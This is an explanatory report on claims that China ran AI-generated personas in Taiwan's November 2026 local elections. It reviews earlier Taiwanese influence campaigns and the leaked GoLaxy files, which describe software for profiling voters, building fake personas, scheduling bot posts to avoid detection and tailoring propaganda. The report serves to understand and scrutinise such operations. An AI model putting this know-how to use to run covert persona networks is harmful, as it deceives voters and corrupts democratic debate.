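# AI personas and Taiwan's November 2026 local elections: the claim that China ran them, and the evidence

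## The claim, the election and the terms needed

On November 24, 2026, four days before local elections in Taiwan, *The New York Times* reported that fake social media accounts, some with AI-made pictures or text, were spreading pro-Beijing political messages to Taiwanese users. The research came from Vanderbilt University and its partner Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese non-profit that studies Chinese influence operations. Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), a news agency's summary of the *Times* article, describes accounts that posted about food, animals and celebrities, then gradually introduced messages favouring China and unification. Some also attacked Taiwan's governing party as corrupt and ineffective.

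The claim was stated with more certainty over time. In *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*, the Portuguese version of the Times article, Barnes (2026) presented the accounts' link to groups aligned with the Chinese government as a belief. By election day the agency's headline had become "China's use of AI personas". The "US report" in the same headline is university research with no connection to the American government. These changes matter because an account can be fake, run by AI or run for the Chinese state, and proof of one is not proof of the others.

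### The elections of November 28

Taiwan elects its local officials on a single day every four years. People call the vote "nine-in-one" because it covers nine kinds of office, from the mayors of the six largest municipalities to village chiefs. In 2026 voters chose 22 mayors and county magistrates, 919 city and county councillors, 204 township mayors and heads of indigenous districts, 2,124 representatives in those townships and districts, and 7,776 village chiefs, for a total of just over 11,000 posts. About 19.6 million people were registered to vote. In races for mayor, magistrate and chief, the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Council districts elect several members each. Each voter picks one candidate, the candidates with the most votes take the seats, and a small number of votes can decide the last seat.

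Most of the attention went to the races for the 22 mayors and magistrates. Some of the big-city races were surprisingly competitive, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan holds elections to choose mayors and other local leaders* (2026). Two parties dominate these contests. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) holds the presidency under Lai Ching-te. The Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, favours closer ties with Beijing and won 14 of the 22 posts in 2022, against five for the DPP. The much smaller Taiwan People's Party held one.

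Lai was not a candidate, but the vote fell in the middle of his presidential term, and the next presidential election is due in early 2028. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters story, called the races for mayor and magistrate a key barometer of support for the DPP. According to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow* (2026), the DPP campaigned in 2022 on national security and resistance to Beijing and had its worst local result in years, and then-President Tsai Ing-wen resigned as party chair.

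The opposition had as much to lose. Ríos (2026), in *Taiwán*, described the elections as a first test of strength for all three parties that would also begin to settle who led them and which allies they would have going into 2028. The Taipei mayoral race drew the most interest. The KMT's Chiang Wan-an was defending the office against the DPP's Puma Shen, who led in some polls. Shen had earlier chaired Doublethink Lab, and that connection is relevant to the lab's findings about attacks on the DPP.

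*Taiwan's 2026 Nine-in-One Elections* (Kagan, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, questions how much local results reveal about a presidential race. Local votes in Taiwan are usually decided by domestic issues. *Taiwan's local elections are about more than local politics* (Grano) lists public transport, housing, infrastructure and city government. It argues that the results would not be a referendum on independence, though they could still show Beijing that its pressure was not winning people over. The DPP won ten of the 22 posts, double its previous share.

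China was not a prominent campaign issue, according to Reuters' *Taiwan candidates campaign for key local elections on final day* (2026), and experts quoted in AP's *Taiwan’s Local Elections* (2026) saw little of the DPP's old appeal to defend Taiwan against the Chinese threat. This makes covert posts harder to spot, because someone who wanted to hurt the DPP did not need to mention China. They could complain about corruption or bad local government, as thousands of genuine opposition voters were doing.

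The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, as its own territory, a claim Taiwan's government rejects. Beijing calls the DPP a "separatist" force and refuses to deal with it, so a weaker DPP and a stronger KMT would give it a more willing partner in Taipei. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Why Taiwan’s 2026 Local Elections Will be Key to PRC Cognitive Warfare*, senior Chinese officials reportedly discussed a task force to interfere in these elections at a Communist Party conference in February 2026. Its online work was meant to damage "Taiwan independence forces", a phrase the party often uses for DPP officials. Beijing has long denied interfering in Taiwanese elections. Even if the reports of the February meeting are right, they establish motive and intent but don't identify which accounts, if any, resulted from it.

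### Threads

Much of the story takes place on Threads, a text-based platform that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched in 2023. Threads filled a gap in Taiwan because Twitter had never become mainstream there, as MIT Technology Review's *Why Threads is suddenly popular in Taiwan* (2024) explains. By the spring of 2024, Threads had led Taiwan's app-store download charts for months.

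A minority of people in Taiwan use Threads, but they use it heavily. Reuters Institute's *Taiwan* (2026), published in June, puts Taiwan's share of worldwide Threads traffic at 21%, from a population of 23 million. Ketagalan Media's *the digital night market why threads is so popular in taiwan* (2026) gives a similar share and adds that only the United States, with more than ten times the people, often ranks higher. Yet in the Reuters Institute's survey, 30% of respondents used Threads and 14% used it for news. In an earlier survey, which the Taipei Times (2025) reported in December 2025, 17.5% of respondents named Threads among their most frequented platforms, while YouTube and Facebook were each named by more than 72%. A campaign confined to Threads would therefore miss most of the electorate.

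On the older networks popular in Taiwan, users mostly saw what people they knew had shared, so a stranger first had to win friends or followers. Threads is attractive to someone with a fake account because software selects much of the feed, and a post can reach people who have never heard of the account. In Dartmouth's *How AI-Generated Cartoons Reshaped Taiwan’s 2024 Protests* (2026), Herbert Chang, a social scientist at Dartmouth College, compares this to a public square.

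Chang and the student Tracy Weener measured one consequence using 62,321 posts about the Bluebird Movement, the 2024 protests against a bill that would have widened the legislature's powers of investigation. Users reposted content in favour of the movement 45% more often than content against it, but posts against it got 28% more views. Chang attributed the gap to "algorithms or other variables". The counts alone cannot separate the effect of the software's ranking of posts from, say, the habits of people who read and never repost. Either way, reposts were a poor guide to what users saw. A new account with few friends therefore has some chance of an audience on Threads, though most posts by most accounts reach few people.

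### Four terms

An *influence operation* is an organised effort to shape opinion in which the organiser hides who is speaking. Propaganda that a Chinese government office posts under its own name is not an influence operation, because the office isn't hiding its identity. Nor is one angry voter opening a second account to agree with the first, because the voter is acting alone.

An *inauthentic account* misrepresents who runs it, whether the operator is a person or software. For example, an office worker in another country who posts as a nurse in Tainan is running an inauthentic account. A nickname alone does not make an account inauthentic, because a real nurse in Tainan who posts as "Night Shift Cat" misleads nobody about anything that matters.

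An *AI persona* is an invented online identity for which AI generates the pictures, the text or both. The term doesn't specify who operates the identity. A person could write every word and use AI only for the picture of a face.

*Attribution* is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who is behind an account or network. It may identify only a country, a company in that country, or the government office that pays the company. One Taiwanese government report from November 2026, which Reuters reviewed, attributed a batch of Threads accounts to operators "in China or Russia" and judged that the accounts were likely meant to influence the local elections. This attribution leaves the country uncertain and names no organisation.

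### Four questions

The claim that China ran AI personas in this election combines four questions: whether the accounts were fake, whether AI ran them, whether China was behind them, and whether they changed any votes.

An invented account illustrates the differences. The Threads profile for "Mei" describes a woman in her twenties from Taichung. Since July, the account has posted about breakfast shops and a grey cat. In November, it posts that the DPP has let her down and that she will stay at home on election day.

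Mei is fake: a man at a marketing company made her up, and he runs thirty similar accounts. An image generator made her face and her cat, but the man writes the posts himself. Mei is therefore an AI persona, but AI does not run her account. The Vanderbilt team calls this mixture a "cyberborg". A headline about "AI accounts" would cover both Mei and a fully automated account.

If the company is in Fujian, across the strait, and a Chinese government office pays it, then China is behind Mei. China would not be behind her if the company were in Taichung and paid by a rival candidate for the city council, even though her face, her cat and her complaint about the DPP would be the same. A reader of Threads could not tell which was the case, and an investigator would need evidence from outside the posts, such as payments or login records.

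Mei has forty followers, most of them other accounts run by the same man, so she changes no votes. If the feed picked up her last post and showed it to 200,000 people, it would still be unclear whether the post changed any. Many of those readers might have planned to stay at home anyway, or might have been put off by Mei and voted DPP. Measuring the post's effect requires some way to estimate what the same people would have done without seeing it, in addition to a count of views.

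Real cases can also fit some parts of the claim and not others. In March 2026 Meta reported that it had disrupted a network from China that posed as Taiwanese. Jao (2026) writes in *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* that the operators appear to have coordinated it by hand. The network was fake and Chinese, but there was no sign that AI ran it. By contrast, Weener and Chang repeatedly found AI-made cartoons of goblins with bluebird wings, which mocked the protesters of 2024, and they treat these as attacks by one Taiwanese camp on another.

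A smear against a DPP candidate does not have to come from Beijing either. SETN's *抹黑沈伯洋「藍色天空」手法全曝光！杜奕瑾揭641網軍跨戰場洗版* reports on a study by Taiwan AI Labs, a Taiwanese research organisation, and the German Institute Taipei. They traced 641 coordinated accounts in a campaign against particular candidates, including Shen, and called the operation highly localised. That description fits a Taiwanese organiser at least as well as a Chinese one.

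People also dispute whether accounts are fake. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) recounts that in mid-October a Taiwanese politician insinuated that people who posted in support of Shen were paid propagandists. Such a charge is easy to make and hard for a genuine supporter to disprove. Even when people agree that accounts are fake, they can still disagree about everything else. When Taiwan's government flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta as part of a Chinese campaign, Meta removed them as fakes but added that none had posted about election topics and that most had no followers.

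Experts told Chew that disinformation can erode trust in the democratic system even where it does not directly influence how people vote. One of the Taiwanese security officials who spoke to Reuters said the aim was to turn people against each other and make them disgusted with democracy. An operation of that kind could succeed without changing the result for any seat, so election results would be a poor measure of its effects.

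## Fake accounts in Taiwanese votes before 2026

Researchers have reported covert campaigns around Taiwan's major votes since 2020, but much less is known about the 2018 local elections. Reconstructing what happened is "practically impossible" without consistent monitoring at the time, according to the International Republican Institute's *Detecting Digital Fingerprints* (2022).

### Content farms and the 2020 vote

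In January 2020 President Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP won a second term by a landslide. Doublethink Lab analysed thousands of online posts from mid-2019 to mid-2020 and published its findings the following year as *Deafening Whispers*. Axios' *Beijing flooded Taiwan with coronavirus disinformation* (2021) lists the four methods the lab found. Chinese state media and other outlets with hidden incentives to cooperate carried propaganda. Chinese nationalists posted and amplified false stories. Some real Taiwanese influencers shared Beijing's messages. Content farms, websites that publish cheaply produced articles in bulk, supplied material that spread through Facebook and YouTube.

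Someone in Taiwan who sees a link to a content farm article in a Facebook group has no easy way to learn who wrote it or paid for it. Content farms can also make money, as Hong Kong Free Press' *Beijing waged disinformation warfare on Taiwan in lead up to elections* (2021) points out, so a farm's owner may publish sensational political articles without any instruction from Beijing.

Doublethink Lab nevertheless traced the posts to coordinated activity by the Chinese party-state. The lab described a chain of command in which bodies such as the Communist Party's Propaganda Department set the message and others, including China's Taiwan Affairs Office, directed the content farms, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China’s Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan*. A second study, by the research company Graphika and two American institutes, found content farms in Malaysia.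 It also found Taiwanese actors at work alongside those linked to the Communist Party, according to the International Republican Institute's *Report Exposes China-Linked Disinformation Targeting Taiwan’s Presidential Election and COVID-19 Response* (2020).

None of the four methods needed AI. The lab's evidence was a collection of posts, not a list of fake accounts, so its size is hard to compare with that of later campaigns. Although Tsai had won easily, the lab's researchers wrote that it would be "too hasty" to call the operation a failure, and they blamed it for dividing Taiwanese society. But the split between the DPP's camp and the KMT's is decades old, and the posts alone cannot show how much they deepened it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cautions that the lab has ties to the DPP through Puma Shen, who chaired the lab when the report came out. These ties make the second study's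 partial confirmation more valuable, though they don't make the findings wrong.

China relied less on content farms from the 2022 local elections onward, as platforms acted against coordinated fake activity. Facebook pages could serve a similar purpose. DFRLab's *Anti-Taiwan influence operation shows shift in tactics* (2023) describes suspicious accounts that shared political material from a set of pages in Taiwanese groups. One page's name translates roughly as "Foodism".

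### The presidential election of January 2024

A month before the January 2024 presidential election, Graphika exposed a network of more than 800 fake profiles and 13 pages on Facebook. *Agitate the Debate*, its report, traces the operation back to May 2022. A persona called "Agitate Taiwan" posted several videos a day on TikTok and YouTube, mostly clips from local news and talk shows with a new title card. Clusters of about a dozen Facebook profiles then shared the videos in groups about Taiwanese politics. The operation promoted the KMT and attacked its rivals, often over domestic matters such as an egg shortage.

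The profiles claimed Taiwanese schools and employers but used other people's photographs. Several "checked in" to the same café on the same day. Different Facebook accounts also posted TikTok links containing the same code. TikTok adds this code when a user copies a video's link, and in Graphika's tests it stayed the same throughout a browser session, so the match suggests that one person copied the links for all of the accounts.

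Graphika had high confidence that the activity was coordinated but did not say who was behind it. The pages' names contained mistakes in written Taiwanese. One page, apparently meant to be called "The People's Verbal Abuse Diary", was named "The People's Only Diary". Such errors suggest that the operators may not have known Taiwanese well, but they don't identify a country. Graphika noted that all three main Taiwanese parties had faced accusations of covert online campaigning. It found a few profile pictures with altered faces but did not report any AI-generated content. Some posts reached the top of Facebook's search results for political hashtags, but Graphika saw little evidence that real users engaged with them.

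AI played a larger part in a campaign that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, tied to Spamouflage. ASPI describes Spamouflage, also known as Dragonbridge, as the Chinese Communist Party's largest network of inauthentic accounts. ASPI's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024) reports that, from January 2, accounts on several platforms promoted "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", a 318-page document that falsely accused the outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity.

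Researchers were puzzled at first, because hardly anyone would read a book sent as spam, but they soon saw that it served as a script for videos. GIJN's *Lessons from Taiwan’s Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave* reports that AI-generated newsreaders and influencers read out short passages in dozens of videos on Instagram and TikTok. ASPI counted at least 490 YouTube videos that referred to the book between January 4 and 10, before YouTube suspended the channels. At least one presenter appeared to come from the American company D-ID, and another from an app by the Chinese company Mobvoi. ASPI did not show that AI also ran the accounts.

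ASPI judged the link to Spamouflage "very likely". Some of the accounts had taken part in the network's earlier campaigns, such as those against Chinese dissidents, and the document's surviving metadata pointed to a word processor that few people use outside mainland China. ASPI also noted that the accounts mostly posted between 9am and 9pm Beijing time. This is weaker evidence, because Taipei is in the same time zone.

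A second network spread forged documents. On January 7 an anonymous user of a hacking forum uploaded a fake DNA test purporting to show that Lai Ching-te, then the DPP's presidential candidate, had an illegitimate child. Inauthentic accounts mentioned the supposed son nearly 20,000 times, more than 13,000 of them on the day before the vote. They had earlier shared what they claimed were leaked Taiwanese government papers. The accounts posed as Indian citizens and also posted about Indian politics. ASPI called a Chinese link "likely", mainly because almost all of the accounts on X had reposted one from a network that Meta had already traced to China. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on Meta's earlier finding and on how well a repost indicates who runs an account.

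Lai won, and ASPI assessed that the campaigns "likely had a minimal impact" on the integrity of the results, giving much of the credit to Taiwanese civil society. The DPP lost its majority in the legislature, but ASPI thought discontent with domestic policy and the cost of living was a more likely reason than Chinese posts. Google, in a report that Jao cites, found almost no engagement from real users with the "Secret History" campaign. Documents leaked in 2025 suggest that GoLaxy, a Beijing company, had also proposed messages for this election.

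### The recall votes of 2025

In the summer of 2025, opponents of the KMT tried to remove its legislators through recall votes. Voters decided on 24 of them on July 26, and all kept their seats. A second round followed on August 23.

Doublethink Lab found 51 accounts posing as Taiwanese women on dating sites, according to Lin's (2026) investigation for the American company NewsGuard, *Chinese Network Launches Hundreds of Fake Dating Accounts*. The accounts published 91 posts, fewer than two each on average, with the same slogan, "I am Taiwanese, and I oppose pan-green", meaning the DPP and its allies. Dozens of dating profiles posting the same political sentence are hard to explain without an organiser, although genuine campaigners also repeat slogans. Lin calls the accounts "China-linked" but does not name an organisation behind them, say how many people saw the posts, or report any use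 of AI.

Most false claims about the July recall vote seem to have come from within Taiwan. Li (2025), in *An Analysis of False Information Surrounding the Taiwanese “Great Recall” Vote*, reviewed claims that the Taiwan FactCheck Center had tracked from mid-June to late July. Most were about voting procedure, including a recycled rumour that election officials were using invisible ink. The claims were mainly text, and Li saw few signs of AI. Two fake video appeals by well-known politicians were old campaign footage edited with simple tools.

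The two findings are compatible because Li counted only false claims. A fact-checker can't correct "I oppose pan-green" because it is an opinion, even if the woman who supposedly holds it doesn't exist. Li acknowledged this gap and called for research into whether AI had produced propaganda without false claims.

Unnamed sources told the Taipei Times about a suspicious account that supported the August recall instead. The account, on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, posed as pro-Taiwan and claimed that Taiwanese soldiers were as eager to fight as Ukrainians. Some of its posts used the simplified characters of mainland China rather than Taiwan's traditional ones. If the account was Chinese, its aim was presumably to make the recall's supporters look reckless.

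### The KMT leadership election

The KMT elected Cheng Li-wun, a former legislator, as its chair on October 18, 2025. She had friendlier views of Beijing than Hau Lung-bin, the former Taipei mayor who began as the favourite. During the campaign, a deepfake (a fake video made with AI) showed Hau kissing a city councillor.

Many other videos used invented people. In *AI Slopaganda in the KMT Election*, the graduate student Mandarin Peel examined a database of pro-Cheng AI videos that a partner of Doublethink Lab had compiled. Most of the YouTube channels had started with other subjects, such as Taiwan's scenery or wildlife documentaries. One channel, Firefly, spent three months on heart-warming stories about Taiwanese people's kindness to foreigners, then switched to an AI-generated woman praising Cheng to the camera. Other channels made the same switch, using one of a few such women, who all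 expressed identical opinions. After the election, most channels went back to harmless subjects, largely gossip about Chinese entertainers. The accounts in the November 2026 *Times* story also began with harmless subjects and moved to politics, so that tactic was at least a year old.

The official figures count videos that discussed the election, not fakes or AI-made videos specifically. Tsai Ming-yen, who heads the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's top intelligence agency, said it had found more than 1,000 TikTok videos about the race and 23 YouTube accounts with about 200 more. The Taipei Times reported that over half of the YouTube accounts were registered overseas, but Tsai did not say where they were registered or which candidates the videos supported.

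KMT figures complained of outside interference, which was unusual for a party that had often disputed such claims. Hau blamed both "foreign forces" and "fellow party members" for false content about him, according to the Taipei Times (2025). His ally Jaw Shaw-kong, a media personality and former vice-presidential candidate, accused China directly. Wu and Lu's *AI Deepfake Sparks Debates over Chinese Interference in KMT Chair Election* reports that Jaw counted up to 900 TikTok videos about Cheng in a month, against some 250 about Hau, and argued that IP addresses, which identify internet connections, showed that some of the online content came from China. Another candidate accused Cheng of being behind the attacks on Hau. Cheng rejected the allegations of Chinese influence, according to Al Jazeera's *Taiwan opposition elects new leader who wants peace with China* (2025).

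IP addresses are a poor guide to whether an account's operator is in Taiwan or abroad, because users can disguise them. *US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election* (Chang, Wang and Fang, 2024) studied PTT, a Taiwanese forum that displays each poster's address. It found accounts with American addresses that behaved just like a set of Taiwan-based ones, and concluded that the users were probably hiding their location.

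The videos contained better clues. Jerry Yu, an analyst at Doublethink Lab, told Mandarin Peel that many of the channels used simplified characters in their subtitles, which he considered strong evidence that they came from mainland China. The near-identical format suggested coordination, as did the timing, with a burst of videos about Cheng peaking a week after she announced her candidacy. But people chasing views also copy successful formats and follow the news. None of these clues connects the channels to the Chinese government, and Mandarin Peel concedes that conclusive proof is impossible.

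Some channels drew millions of views, far more than the fake profiles of 2023 appear to have reached. But a network engineer whom Wu and Lu interviewed expected accounts less than a month old to have little effect. Yu, by contrast, argued that Cheng, an outsider in the party, could not have won unless the videos had made a "big difference". Cheng's victory is weak evidence for that, because she campaigned well, had the support of senior party figures and won by more than 14 percentage points. The views also came from the general public, while only party members could vote.

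### What had changed by late 2025

AI had made video cheap to produce. In Yu's view, propagandists used it mainly to make more material faster, and convincing viewers that the videos were real mattered less. Mandarin Peel gives the small example of a TikTok account that posted comic remixes of a Taiwanese politician and had no clear link to the KMT race. In the 16 days after the account turned to AI-generated video, it posted 60% more videos than in the previous 16. Average views per video barely changed, but total views rose from just over 600,000 to nearly a million.

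The number of known fake accounts had also grown, from 28,216 in 2024 to 45,590 in 2025, according to National Security Bureau figures reported by the Taipei Times. The bureau's count of disinformation items rose only about 7%, to 2.3 million. Both totals depend on how hard the bureau looked and what it chose to count, so a rise of more than 60% in detected accounts does not mean the real number grew as much.

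Most of the political material still came from Taiwan's own disputes. For example, a rumour that the United States was hollowing out TSMC, Taiwan's biggest chipmaker, started in Taiwan in 2021, and media groups linked to the Chinese Communist Party then exaggerated it, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Attribution still relied mostly on slips in language, shared habits and links to older networks.

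There was also no evidence that AI was running the accounts. The bureau said Chinese agencies had hired technology companies to develop programs that manage automated accounts. Researchers, however, had documented AI-made faces, voices and videos in the 2024 and 2025 election campaigns but had not shown that software, rather than people, decided what the accounts posted.

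## The GoLaxy documents of August 2025

In August 2025, two researchers at Vanderbilt University revealed the contents of internal files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that analyses online opinion for government and business clients. The files describe software for studying people on social media, running fake accounts and helping to write their posts. By the end of the year, the files had become the basis for predictions that China would use AI personas in Taiwan's 2026 elections.

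### The leak and its release

Brett Goldstein, a computer scientist and former Pentagon official, leads the Wicked Problems Lab at the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security. In April 2025 a colleague sent him a link to files in Mandarin. He pasted passages into a large language model to find out what the files were about, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. He then brought in Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and has lived in Taiwan. Benson was "very skeptical" at first.

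Goldstein told reporters that the sender was a security researcher, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). The original leaker appears to have been an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). GoLaxy's reaction suggests that the files are genuine, because the company began removing references to its national security work from its website after the *Times* contacted it. A leaker with a grievance may still have picked the files that look worst for the company.

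Goldstein and Benson presented their reading of the documents in a guest essay for the *Times*, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). On September 8, the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) announced the release of the documents, nearly 400 pages in all. In the online archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson invite policymakers, journalists and the public to examine the evidence directly.

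The archive mixes sales scripts, software designs, staff plans, research proposals and a report on Taiwanese public opinion. Most of the files are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. A sales script shows what GoLaxy wanted a client to believe, while a count of stored records is better evidence of what the company had.

### The system, step by step

GoLaxy calls the system GoPro, or the Smart Propaganda System. It described the system as the work of more than 50 people in a script for a presentation to leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research body whose computing institute founded the company. The script treats Hong Kong's 2020 national security law as recent, so it was probably written about two years before ChatGPT's release.

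The system first collects posts, and this part worked. An internal progress report lists 32,148,771 Twitter accounts and about 246 million pieces of Twitter content, with even more from the Chinese platform Weibo. It also gives internal network addresses where staff could search the data, which a sales brochure would have no reason to include.

The next step is profiling the people behind the accounts. The same report sets a goal of 200,000 profiles of Twitter users in Hong Kong, covering gender, age, occupation, location and education. By then the team had found about 170,000 accounts that probably belonged to people there, so its search tool worked, but the full set of profiles was still a goal. The script also advertises psychological portraits of whole groups. But the design document for the group-analysis software lists ordinary details such as birthdays, follower counts and common topics,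 so the psychological portraits look more like a sales claim.

GoLaxy could also map opinion across a society. Its report on Taiwan for the week to December 1, 2023 covers 634,448 posts, comments and other reactions, and follows the three main parties' campaigns day by day. The company found that only 6% of reactions were positive when the KMT's presidential candidate proposed letting mainland Chinese students work in Taiwan. The report is a finished product, though it reads much like the work of human analysts with good search tools.

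GoLaxy also had a more ambitious scheme for Taiwan, which was still at the planning stage. It wanted to gather at least 50,000 news articles and sort the people in them into four groups (hardliner, friendly, swing and objective), with at least 1,000 key people in each. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports these details from Doublethink Lab's analysis of the files.

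The files' material on building personas consists of a sales claim, some evidence of a small working operation, and a plan. The script claims "hundreds" of humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. Slides for an account-management product explain how an operator would give each invented person a nationality, a language, a time zone, hobbies and political leanings. The software would then carry out routine activity matching that profile to keep the account looking active.

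Doublethink Lab tied only four accounts to GoLaxy with confidence, partly because company engineers followed or befriended two of them. The lab could easily have missed others, but four is far fewer than hundreds. Ohlberg (2026) adds in *Outsourcing Influence* that GoLaxy seems to have struggled to create fake personas on platforms such as Facebook and was short of money. A set of at least 100 personas that could chat in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hoklo and English was only a plan.

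The step that drew the most attention is writing messages for individual readers. Suppose the software has identified one voter as a Kaohsiung shop owner worried about rent and another as a retired teacher worried about her pension. A campaign against the DPP would send the first a complaint about rents and the second a complaint about pensions, each from a persona the reader might like. If either replied, the software would continue the conversation as that persona. In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action*, Goldstein called this ability to tailor messages "down to the individual" new.

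Goldstein and Benson acknowledged in their essay that the documents contained no specific examples of such conversations. The writing tools in the script can continue a sentence, suggest source material, generate long texts and turn one draft into several with the same meaning. The script describes adapting content to a region's politics and an audience's habits, which is less specific than writing to one person. Tailoring messages to individuals was therefore at most a claimed ability, and the November 2026 study found no such messages in Taiwan.

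Posting seems to have worked, at least on a small scale. Scheduling rules in a November 2020 note allowed several bots to publish the same message at once, which is the opposite of tailoring. A single bot could not repeat a message within four hours, and publishing one tied up the bot for five minutes. Likes and follows had to be hours apart, partly because the team had too few internet addresses. These limits suggest that the engineers had real accounts to protect.

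It is less clear that software decided what to post. Slides on a Hong Kong election describe another plan, to build up a batch of accounts that would try to divide critics of China by replying to them with "rational" comments. People would write the comments with help from algorithms. Ohlberg concluded in April 2026 that fully autonomous systems in the Chinese industry still seemed to be largely in testing and that most systems relied on human operators.

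The evidence is weakest for the last step, adjusting to the response. A speech to the Academy's leaders lists evaluation and feedback among the technical problems GoPro solves, but a research proposal in the same archive lists measuring propaganda's effects among the subjects to be studied. Another proposal is to look for weaknesses in platforms' recommendation software, so that fake accounts could push chosen messages into users' feeds. That would be valuable on a platform like Threads, but the proposal describes research the team wanted to do.

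In its presentation to the Academy, GoLaxy's team said it had taken only "the first step" of a long march and that the system could not yet fully serve the state's needs abroad. The team was asking for support, so it had reason both to boast about its progress and to stress how much work remained.

### Whom GoLaxy profiled

Published totals differ, mainly because Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab each produced figures from the files and later articles changed the wording. The table compares the figures in Goldstein and Benson's essay with those The Online Citizen took from Doublethink Lab.

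| | The Salt Lake Tribune (Vanderbilt's figures) | The Online Citizen (Doublethink Lab's figures) |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | at least 117 members | all members of the 117th Congress |
| Other Americans | over 2,000 political figures and thought leaders | more than 4,000 political figures, 5,000 journalists and others |
| Taiwan | over 5,000 social media accounts | about 23 million household registration records, and files on 170 politicians |

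The number 117 appears in one account as a count of people and in another as the number of a Congress. This looks like a mix-up, but both accounts could be right about different files. The *Times*, whose reporters reviewed the documents, counted 117 "current and former" members of Congress and noted that all the lawmakers listed were Republicans. That fits a real list of 117 people. The 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to early 2023, had more than 500 members. Doublethink Lab's figure refers to a template for a dashboard on American elections. Defense One called the 117 "sitting" lawmakers, which doesn't fit the *Times* account.

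The *Times* also reported a separate group of 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters, which is easy to confuse with Doublethink Lab's 4,000 political figures. The newspaper could not tell from the documents how detailed the data on American politicians were. An entry might hold little more than a name, a party and some public posts.

The Taiwanese household figure comes from Doublethink Lab and does not appear in the Vanderbilt essay or the *Times* report. That many records would cover almost everyone in Taiwan. The lab traced them to closed databases, so GoLaxy did not simply copy them from public websites. A registration record can help identify a person but gives little indication of what would persuade them. The files on the 170 politicians also list employment, education and religion, and include a short biography.

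### Hong Kong and Taiwan

In Hong Kong, GoLaxy worked on the reaction to the 2020 national security law, which restricted political dissent. According to the script, the company started with about 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users and picked out more than 3,000 main participants and over 100 opinion leaders. A companion text adds that the system then quickly hit back at these targets' "fallacies". The 180,000 were therefore the accounts GoLaxy searched, and the number of people it answered is unknown. The essay describes "an army of fake profiles" correcting critics, which suggests more than the few hundred accounts GoLaxy claimed.

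The *Times* found a second case in the documents, from China's Covid lockdowns, when GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the government's pandemic policies. The campaign does not seem to have made much difference, since public opposition eventually forced the government to change course.

The best evidence about Taiwan is GoLaxy's weekly report of December 1, 2023, written about six weeks before the presidential election. It ends with advice to "our side", including a recommendation to mobilise a "net army" (organised online commenters) against the DPP's claims that the KMT was selling out Taiwan. GoLaxy was thus recommending covert political action in a Taiwanese election.

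It is unclear whether anyone followed the advice. Goldstein and Benson wrote that GoLaxy "most likely supplied" information on Taiwanese political debate, and the *Times* could not determine whether the company had used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. Graphika's Facebook network, exposed the same month, also promoted the KMT. But Graphika named no operator, and many people wanted the KMT to win, so this doesn't show that the network was following the advice.

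### Ties to the state and the denial

GoLaxy told the Academy's leaders that several state bodies, including the Ministry of State Security (China's main spy agency) and military intelligence, already used parts of GoPro. Doublethink Lab found a client list that also names the Taiwan Affairs Office and Unit 61716, a military unit in Fuzhou responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. If the list is accurate, GoLaxy was working for the organisations most likely to want covert online posts in Taiwan.

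A company seeking money has reason to exaggerate its client list. The GoPro team's plan for 2021 describes 2020 and 2021 as a period of internal development and schedules the search for core users for 2022 and 2023. State bodies may already have used the monitoring tools when the plan was written, but the complete system had apparently not yet found its main customers. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) are careful to write that GoLaxy "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and military institutions.

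Some evidence of GoLaxy's ties to the Chinese state comes from outside the company. Government entities own almost a third of GoLaxy, directly or through other companies, according to corporate records in The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). Its largest shareholder is Sugon, a state-backed supercomputing company. Its customers include Communist Party internet offices in Tibet and Qinghai, and a buyer listed only as "A Unit", a label that military and intelligence agencies often use. Former American officials told the *Times* that US spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence and internal security agencies.

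GoLaxy denied most of this. It told the *Times* that it was a "purely independent commercial enterprise", was not creating a bot network and had done no work related to Hong Kong or other elections. The last denial conflicts with its own script and its weekly report on Taiwan. GoLaxy also said its products relied mainly on open-source data and it did not specially collect data on US officials. That may be true in a narrow sense, since politicians' public posts are open-source data.

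State ownership does not mean that an official approves every post. Goldstein and Benson noted that nobody had publicly confirmed formal government control, but the American officials who spoke to the *Times* believed that the Communist Party had ultimate control. Benson and Goldstein's later paper describes a common arrangement in which the Academy develops technology and creates companies that sell it to state institutions. Ohlberg describes GoLaxy as one of many firms with similar products in an industry that mainly helps officials inside China watch for online criticism. A fake account in Taiwan could therefore come from a Chinese contractor other than GoLaxy.

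### From the documents to the 2026 elections

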